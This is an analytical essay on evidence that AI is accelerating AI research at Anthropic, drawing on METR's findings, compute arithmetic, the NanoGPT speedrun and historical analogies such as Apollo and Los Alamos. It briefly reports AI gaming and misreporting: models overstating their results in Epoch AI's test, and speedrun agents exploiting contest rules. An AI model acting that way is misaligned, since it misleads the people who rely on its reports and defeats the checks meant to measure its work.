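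The best-known result comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier put its trend at about 13.6 points a year, so the new pace would be about 26. Naam's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's index, that length used to grow nearly sevenfold a year and now grows about 36-fold.

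Considering METR's other evidence as well, most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and they still disagree among themselves. The team had not expected much acceleration because of diminishing returns to research.

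METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Other causes probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

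Anthropic had been more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, though it had become less sure of this because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. The two estimates are close, however. If research supplies two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, then for progress to be 1.7 times as fast, research must be about 2.05 times as fast. That is just above the doubling that Anthropic did not believe it had reached two months earlier.

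A few days before METR's report, Anthropic changed its position in a filing for its initial public offering. According to Ball, the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such filings, so the wording is weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

### How well the index measures progress

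In the spring of 2026, the case for an acceleration depended on one model. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line, about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above the line. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the acceleration at that time as either 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on where one places the break in the trend. Because the estimate changes so much with that choice, it is weak evidence about the long run.

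Mythos might also have been an unusually large model, in which case its lead would be a single jump and later models would fall back towards the old trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train it. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run growth in training compute, so Mythos may have been large only compared with Anthropic's other models.

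The models that Anthropic trained next make a single jump less likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone are consistent with one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models also raised the estimated acceleration. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

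Nobody outside Anthropic can test those models, and a company may tune its models to its own benchmarks more than to outside ones. The time horizon would be a natural check, but the available tasks are too short to measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The AECI also covers mostly tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the index may rise faster than a model's ability to choose a research direction or judge an ambiguous result. If a model's value as a researcher depends equally on both kinds of ability, and only progress on checkable tasks has accelerated, a 1.9-fold acceleration on the index would mean a 1.45-fold acceleration in research value.

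Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration, which came with reasoning models, was also uneven. On three measures, capabilities rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. A take-off would need AI to improve at machine learning, so this exception deserves more attention than one benchmark out of four normally would.

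METR also cautions that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Reasoning models could have produced part of this effect. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled when it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and has not changed since. METR's comparison period would then contain about twelve months at the old pace and eight at the doubled one, averaging 1.4 times the old pace. Progress after October 2025 would look 1.4 times as fast as in the comparison period, although it had not sped up since February. That is close to the bottom of METR's range, so a slow baseline could explain a good part of the acceleration but probably not all of it.

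The estimate could also be too low. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects on the world. A one-year average also hides any change in the last few months.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

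METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose whether they depended on removed material. They do, so outsiders can see what METR believes but cannot check its reasoning for mistakes. This matters most for the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because estimating AI's share requires combining many kinds of evidence, whereas the rise in the index is a number with an error range. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence, even with all the data.

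Mowshowitz thinks the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is plausible, since METR's staff changed their minds after seeing it. But the evidence seems hard to interpret, since they changed their minds several times before tentatively concluding that there would be no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months.

### Faster growth in which compute?

David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were among the sceptics after the report came out. Ball describes two objections from sceptics: that the report lacks rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities.

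METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have improved the models throughout, but it could not explain why they began to improve more quickly.

Experiments and AI assistants need compute as well, and METR's summary does not rule out faster growth in either. Ball stresses the compute for assistants, because at Anthropic they write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

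Redwood Research's formula gives a rough idea of how much each could explain. It implies that a 1.9-fold pace requires research to go 2.35 times as fast. If uplift keeps its exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute gets the remaining 0.45, each of the following combinations would produce that result.

| Uplift from AI | Experiment compute, compared with its old trend |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times |
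| 2.5 (Kwa's final guess) | 2.2 times |
| 3.7 (close to METR's 80%) | 1.4 times |
| 4.7 | no change |

Experiments alone are an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic would have needed almost seven times as many chips for them as expected from the old trend. The middle rows are harder to tell apart. If Anthropic had about twice the expected compute for experiments, which is not a large departure for a company growing this quickly, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough. METR had the figures to check this, but the public does not have them.

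Assistants need compute to do any work, so the compute that runs them is part of the uplift. METR and its critics could therefore both be right, because AI could have done most of the additional research while most of the additional AI came from Anthropic spending more on compute. The implications for a take-off depend on why the agents became more useful. If Anthropic simply ran ten times as many, it has to pay for another tenfold increase to get the next gain, and investors will eventually refuse to fund it. If earlier research made the agents smarter or cheaper to run, those improvements help produce the next gain.

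Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This total can grow faster even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose. Forecasters who use revenue to measure AI progress can mistake such a change in shares for faster progress. Anthropic's revenue can pay for many agents for now, but if its tenfold growth ends, the company will lose the easiest way to pay for ten times as many.

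### How much of the work AI leads

AI that mostly assists people can double a company's pace, but the forecasts of a fast take-off depend on AI that works without people. Anthropic began publishing a measure of this autonomy in September. It uses internal records, such as Slack messages, to place each piece of AI research and development on a scale that Epoch AI devised.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds a problem, develops a solution and deploys it without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% of the work that Claude led in August was at AL4. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

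A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but part of it could come from how it was measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the field has no standard way of measuring automation and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. Staff may also hand over more tasks because a manager encourages it or because they have come to trust Claude, so the share could grow faster than Claude's abilities.

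Under Amdahl's law, the 26% of work that Claude leads can explain only a small part of the speed-up. If the shares measure how long the work took before AI, and everything Claude leads now takes no time, the company's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach 2.35 with the last 10% taking as long as before, the 64% on which people and AI collaborate would also have to go twice as fast. This fits what staff told METR. Most of the gain so far would then come from work in which a person is still closely involved.

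OpenAI's tests on its own research tasks support the same conclusion. Its models succeeded at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 15 minutes, the figure Naam uses in his case against an imminent runaway. Models with this limit could still raise productivity substantially if somebody checks their work. An eight-hour project contains 32 steps of 15 minutes. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and one undetected failure ruins the project, an AI working alone finishes fewer than one project in a thousand. If a researcher catches each failure and has the AI try again, the same project takes about 40 attempts instead of 32.

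An agent would do better than this on real projects, because it can notice some of its own mistakes. The calculation still shows why a company could gain a great deal from AI long before the AI can work unsupervised. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the AI would finish 72% of the projects without help. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn an assistant into an autonomous researcher within one or two generations of models.

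In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested a more creative part of research. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found but the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

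This comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to find it. The test also covers only one method, and it is hard to repeat because each new generation of models learns about the latest human discoveries in training. The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, which may be more worrying for an automated research loop. A human supervisor can discount an exaggerated result, but automated researchers that accepted one another's results without checking them would use scarce compute to build on gains that do not exist.

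### People and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a more precise comparison between people and agents. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR used the contest to measure what it calls an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a human researcher and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets, and the human is better value at larger ones.

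To estimate the human labour involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model judge the work behind each record. METR combined the rough figures from both methods into an estimate of about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which gives some support to the view that AI labour will speed up this kind of research.

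METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR retested it. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, saved about 1.3 and 0.9 seconds respectively. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Model | Confirmed gain in speed | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | If they need $2,500 | If they need $10,000 |
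|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

METR's central estimate is that a person could have matched Opus 4.8's whole gain for about $3,750. The agents' costs were partly due to METR's set-up, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills and the agents had 32 chips available the whole time. A more economical set-up would have made the same improvements cheaper, but METR doubts that it would have led to larger ones.

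The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, though he described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. It also used its own logs to find where time was being lost, then rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips. The maintainer liked this change best. Other changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping the training run as soon as it reached the target.

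Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own test looks very different, but the starting points were different too. A skilled person could make Anthropic's code four times as fast in a day, so it had a lot of room for improvement. The speedrun did too at first, when people set records mostly by bringing in techniques already known elsewhere, at a cost of only about $200 for each 1%. Current agents seem excellent at applying known techniques and much weaker once those run out. A company's most important training code is probably closer to the later speedrun, since its best engineers have worked on it for years.

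The test leaves out people working with AI, who account for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. It also used models older than the ones Anthropic finished in the autumn. But the speedrun should suit AI better than most research does, because it has a single goal and scoring a result takes little time and compute. Agents that gain 1.5% on it are not close to running a company's research on their own.

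The human record also gives some evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find. As the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1% reduction took about the same amount of work. METR was surprised by this and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The estimates of human effort are also rough enough that they could hide a moderate increase in the work needed for each reduction.

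### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research in general, the number of published discoveries should be rising faster. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected the public records they could find. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no dramatic acceleration in optimisation, which covers faster algorithms and more efficient code.

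The order makes sense because existing software contains a huge number of flaws, and an agent can often prove that it has found one by exploiting it. In optimisation, an agent competes with everyone who has already worked on the same problem. The finding on mathematics is already out of date, because AI solved a Millennium problem that autumn. Of the three fields, though, optimisation is the most similar to the search for better training methods.

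A company has little reason to publish a training method that puts it ahead. Cunningham and Rush consider it quite plausible that AI companies are making discoveries they do not disclose, and Anthropic's redactions are an example of such secrecy. The flat public record suggests that AI has not made optimisation easy for everyone, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside Anthropic.

### Three histories with the same average

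The measurements are fairly consistent with each other. Anthropic's models are improving faster, mainly because people with AI assistants get more research done, and AI working alone still adds little on the hardest problems. These findings are compatible with a fast take-off, with lossy self-improvement and with a world that changes slowly, mainly because the 1.9 figure is a one-year average that at least three different histories would produce.

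| Pace between October 2025 and October 2026 (old pace = 1) | Average over the year | Average over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 1.9 and stays there | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rises steadily from 1 to 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7, if the rise continues |
| Jumps to 2.8 and falls steadily back to 1 | 1.9 | 1, if it stays there |

People who expect a fast take-off see a steady rise over the year, and can point to the recent further increase in growth rates and to Claude's growing share of the work. Lambert and Naam would expect something like the first row, with a useful gain that takes more spending to maintain. METR judged that the pace was still about double in October, which is evidence against the last row, but its range of 1.3 to 3 includes both 1.9 and 2.8.

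Narayanan and Kapoor can accept any of the three. They already expect rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check. Their forecast is about tasks without such checks and how fast organisations change, so a doubled pace on Anthropic's index, which measures neither, does not contradict it.

Another year of the index would settle some of this. The first full year gave an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a second-year average of 3.7 would be clearly above that range, but an average of 2.3 could mean either slow acceleration or none. Forecasters would also need to know whether Anthropic had changed its benchmarks in the meantime, because a test can't measure further progress once models reach the top score.

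Figures on compute would help more. Anthropic could publish ratios comparing the growth rates of its experiment compute and its spending on agents with those before October 2025, without revealing which methods work. If the pace of progress rose again while both ratios stayed flat, better AI would be the likely cause. If spending on agents grew tenfold for every small gain in pace, the acceleration would last only as long as the company could afford such increases. McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish an analysis of the speed of its progress.

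The index also reacts late, because a better research process changes the scores only after a company has used it to train a model. The expenditure horizon could give an earlier sign. It exists because agents at present run out of improvements sooner than people do. If agents' returns fell no faster than people's, a company would not do better at any budget by switching back to human researchers. METR notes that if this held across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated research.

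Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's view would require measuring progress on work that can't be scored automatically. Experts could grade research papers or project plans from successive models without knowing which model wrote them. If the grades improved at the old pace while the AECI kept accelerating, the doubling would apply mostly to checkable tasks. If the grades also improved faster, a shortage of checkable tasks would no longer be a good reason to expect AI research to slow down.

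## What lunar settlement and other past forecasts can teach

Forecasts of a take-off in 2027 mostly extend recent trends, and similar forecasts have been wrong before. The United States landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, twelve years after the first satellite, and many people then expected lunar bases within a few decades, but nobody has built one. A sceptic can argue that the same will happen with AI, where rapid successes make the next step look close even though it requires far more resources than the earlier steps.

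### Plans for the Moon after Apollo

In June 1969, a month before the first Moon landing, NASA's internal plans already included a lunar base by 1976, according to the agency's *55 Years Ago*. That September the Space Task Group, led by Vice President Spiro Agnew, sent its proposals to President Richard Nixon. *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) said that a station in lunar orbit, followed by a base on the surface, was possible from the second half of the 1970s. It also concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years.

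The public was enthusiastic too. In 1968 the airline Pan Am opened a waiting list for flights to the Moon. It expected them to start in 2000, though it admitted that fuel was expensive and that the Moon had no accommodation. The list had 25,000 names by the day of the first landing, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and about 93,000 by 1971, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. Joining was free, so the list is better evidence of what people hoped for than of what they expected.

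The planners of lunar settlement knew what the next step would cost, although Pan Am's customers may not have. The analogy with AI usually includes the claim that people overlooked this cost. The Space Task Group calculated that its most ambitious option, with a lunar base and a Mars expedition in the mid-1980s, would raise NASA's funding from $4 billion a year to between $8 billion and $10 billion by 1980. It had also worked out a faster programme, limited only by technology, and rejected it as unaffordable. The group offered Nixon a choice of plans without predicting which he would pay for, and it pointed out why he might refuse. Frustration at Soviet successes had helped persuade Americans to pay for Apollo, and by 1969 they had won the race.

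### Why nobody built the bases

NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and the agency shut down production of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the astronauts, in 1968. By September 1969 annual spending had fallen from almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and the workforce, including contractors, from 420,000 to 190,000. Nixon thought the new plans far too expensive while the Vietnam War and domestic programmes also needed money. NASA cancelled three of the remaining landings in 1970, and the last crew visited the Moon in 1972. Nixon approved only one of the Space Task Group's major projects, the space shuttle. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in 1964 and 1965 but has averaged about 0.7% since Apollo, according to The Space Report's *Space Data Insights*. The Planetary Society puts the share in 2025 at 0.35%.

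Scott Alexander argues in *Promising The Moon* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) that there are no lunar colonies because nobody had a good reason to pay for them. Technology advances towards what is useful and profitable, he says, unless a government or a tycoon pays for something else. Antarctica is much easier to live in than the Moon, and it has no cities either. In 2019 Alexander withdrew the post's broader claim that technological progress had not slowed since 1970, but his explanation for the missing colonies does not depend on that claim.

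Nobody tested the technology needed to build cities on the Moon. Some defenders of the old forecasts nevertheless say that people could have built them before 2000, so the forecasters were right about technology and wrong only about policy. Yet the Space Task Group still wanted research on the effects of long spaceflights on the body and mind, and on life support reliable enough for a trip to Mars. The money ran out before anyone learned which technical problems would have come next. Apollo is therefore good evidence that a trend can end for lack of money, but very weak evidence on whether AI researchers will run out of ideas.

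### Apollo and AI compared

Apollo's funding was already falling when it succeeded, while investment in AI is still growing. The management scholar Gautam Mukunda notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone expect about $760 billion of capital spending in 2026. Apollo also had a single customer, the American government, whose main reason for paying disappeared once it had won the race to the Moon. AI companies have many customers and several rivals, so one company's success gives the others more reason to spend.

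AI progress could slow down even if funding doesn't fall, because the current trend depends on spending multiplying each year. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model rises about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that suggest OpenAI's training costs are roughly $10 billion. After three more years at that rate, training would cost $1.25 trillion, well above what Mukunda's four companies together spend on all their buildings and equipment. If costs only tripled each year, the figure would be $270 billion.

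Raffel's own comparison is with supersonic airliners. In the mid-1960s, after planes had been getting faster for many years, Boeing gave a supersonic airliner priority over the 747. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time was not worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel wonders whether people will similarly decide that existing language models are good enough. He describes a programmer who asked Claude Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built a system for running the app and taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

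Supersonic flight is a closer parallel to AI than lunar settlement is, because its future depended on ordinary customers. But the most important customer for a take-off is the AI company itself. A better model may help researchers find the next training method, whereas a faster plane does not help engineers design its successor. An AI company could therefore have good reason to pay for a model more capable than most of its users need.

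Lunar settlement also lacked this feedback. Every landing used up a Saturn V, and one landing did not make the next much cheaper. The Space Task Group proposed reusable vehicles to bring the cost down, but people would still have had to do the engineering. Apollo therefore cannot show whether r, the returns to research, is high enough for AI to keep accelerating.

Apollo and AI are more alike in their need for large physical inputs. Apollo needed rockets, launch sites and hundreds of thousands of workers, and AI needs chips, data centres and electricity. An older project makes it easier to judge how much brilliant researchers can achieve without such inputs.

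### Los Alamos and the uranium plants

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is famous for the physicists who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's accounts up to the end of 1945 to show that the laboratory received $74 million of nearly $1.9 billion, or 4%. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, thinks Germany was never close to a bomb because it never began production on an industrial scale.

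Mukunda applies the 4% figure to AI and argues that intelligence alone will not bring unlimited progress. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, who told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

The scientists at Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, but a better bomb design could make the plants' output go much further. After the first test explosion in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium meant for Little Boy, the bomb later dropped on Hiroshima, to make several bombs of a more efficient type. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he did not want to wait for the redesign. Better algorithms can similarly get more out of the same chips.

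The timing of the costs also differs. Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money went on one-off costs, mainly construction, and the rest on operations. Brookings, an American think tank, puts the average cost of the first four bombs at $5 billion in 1996 prices, but the same plants could then make more bombs. The argument for a software intelligence explosion likewise starts with a company that has already built its data centres. Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence against rapid progress on existing chips, but stronger evidence against forecasts in which AI quickly produces something that needs new factories, such as a much larger supply of chips.

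### Nanotechnology and the unstoppable bomber

In the 1990s the engineer Eric Drexler and others expected molecular nanotechnology. They worried that its tiny machines might copy themselves until they consumed everything around them, a danger known as "grey goo". Yudkowsky, then about twenty, predicted that the technology would exist by 2010. The effort to build it had largely collapsed by the end of the 2000s and has made little progress since.

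The nanotechnology forecasts uncomfortably resemble forecasts of a take-off. Both involve machines that make more machines, and some of the same people made both kinds of forecast. But the nanotechnology forecasts relied on theoretical arguments that such machines were possible. Nobody had a crude version that worked and improved every year, as AI does. Their failure is therefore a stronger warning about forecasts of what might follow a take-off than about the take-off itself. Cotra's forecast that superhuman AI would soon develop this same nanotechnology also depends on theory, with no working prototype to extrapolate from.

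Some failed predictions were wrong mainly about method and timing. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that no defence could stop bombers from reaching their targets. Radar and better fighter planes soon made bombers far less effective than he had feared, and cities proved harder to destroy. But nuclear missiles later allowed countries to devastate each other with little hope of defence.

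Such cases suggest that forecasters should expect delays, even if they cannot name the cause. Simple models of a dramatic process leave out obstacles that nobody has thought of yet, and an unforeseen factor is more likely to break a feedback loop than to strengthen it. The nuclear chain reaction is the obvious exception. Fermi's team could measure how close the reactor was to running away, and physicists had a well-tested theory that left little room for surprises, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI research.

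The argument is weaker when surprises can also speed up progress. Researchers look for unexpected shortcuts and use the ones they find, and automated researchers would do the same. The argument also provides no estimate of how long the delays would be. A two-year delay would make a forecast for 2027 wrong, but it would hardly matter to someone asking whether a fast take-off will ever happen.

### Early forecasts of AI

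AI also has a record of failed predictions, which Muehlhauser (2016) traced to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them within 20 to 50 years, that is, by 2022.

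Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how bad this record is. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require them to adapt to rough surroundings or deal with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the Moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

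After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The great optimism about human-level AI came mainly from one period, when the field was young and had no long trend to extend, so the common claim that AI researchers have promised it in every decade is wrong. Even so, Good's forecasts show that someone can describe a feedback loop clearly and still be wrong by decades about when it will start.

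### Forecasts that were too cautious

Recent AI forecasts have often erred in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, mocks people who expect every exponential trend to level off just as they are looking at it. Official solar power forecasts predicted a levelling off year after year while installations kept growing. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that progress would flatten, but the next model released exceeded their forecast. Even the AI Futures Project, whose members expect a fast take-off sooner than most, had thought the speed-up of late 2026 very unlikely.

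Alexander accepts that growth does end. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. His point is that a forecaster needs to know why a trend will end in order to say when. Someone who knows nothing about the causes can fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, then

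chance that it lasts at least t more years = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years. The trend then has a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

Applied to spaceflight in 1969, twelve years after the first satellite, the rule gives a 20% chance that the run of successes would end within three years. The Moon landings did end in 1972, which by this rule was unlikely but not astonishing.

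The rule gives less support to a fast take-off than it may seem to, because it estimates how long a trend will last, and a take-off would also break the trend. The estimate depends mostly on when the trend is taken to have started. With T at seven years, the chance of any change within the next year, up or down, is only 12.5%. But if METR is right that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed after October 2025, the latest trend is only about a year old, and the chance of another change within a year is close to one half.

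### How often technology forecasts come true

A list of famous failures leaves out the dull forecasts that came true, so studies that score many forecasts by the same standard are more informative. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes several such studies. In a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead did.

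A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. That allows three years either way for an event predicted ten years ahead, but only three months for a superhuman AI researcher predicted in November 2026 to arrive in September 2027. A forecast can fail this test and still be close enough to matter. The success rates are a reason to distrust precise dates, but they do not show whether the failed forecasts were too early or too late, so they are not a reason to assume that the true date is later than predicted.

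Another study checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Computing may be easier to forecast because its hardware improved steadily. But Minsky was wrong when he wrote in the same year that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

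### How much weight an analogy can bear

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects human-level AI much later than most experts do, says of his favourite analogy, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." Most people who compare AI with Apollo or Los Alamos probably chose their examples in a similar way. People can cite the nuclear chain reaction to support a fast take-off or the supersonic airliner to argue against one.

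The same story can support both sides of the debate. Mukunda tells how Samuel Langley failed to fly in 1903 despite having $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. The Wrights succeeded after testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda concludes that intelligence needs quick feedback from the world. Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion could reply that clever people with small, cheap experiments beat a rival with far more resources. A sceptic could answer that Langley had also relied on small experiments, and that his plane crashed because his models did not scale up.

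An analogy is most useful when it suggests something to check about AI itself. Apollo raises the question of who will pay for the next tenfold increase in compute, and whether those funders will still have a reason to pay once they have what they wanted. Los Alamos raises the question of how much of the remaining work needs new factories. We can learn very little from these cases about whether better AI makes the next improvement easier to find, because rockets, airliners and uranium plants did not do any of the research that improved them.
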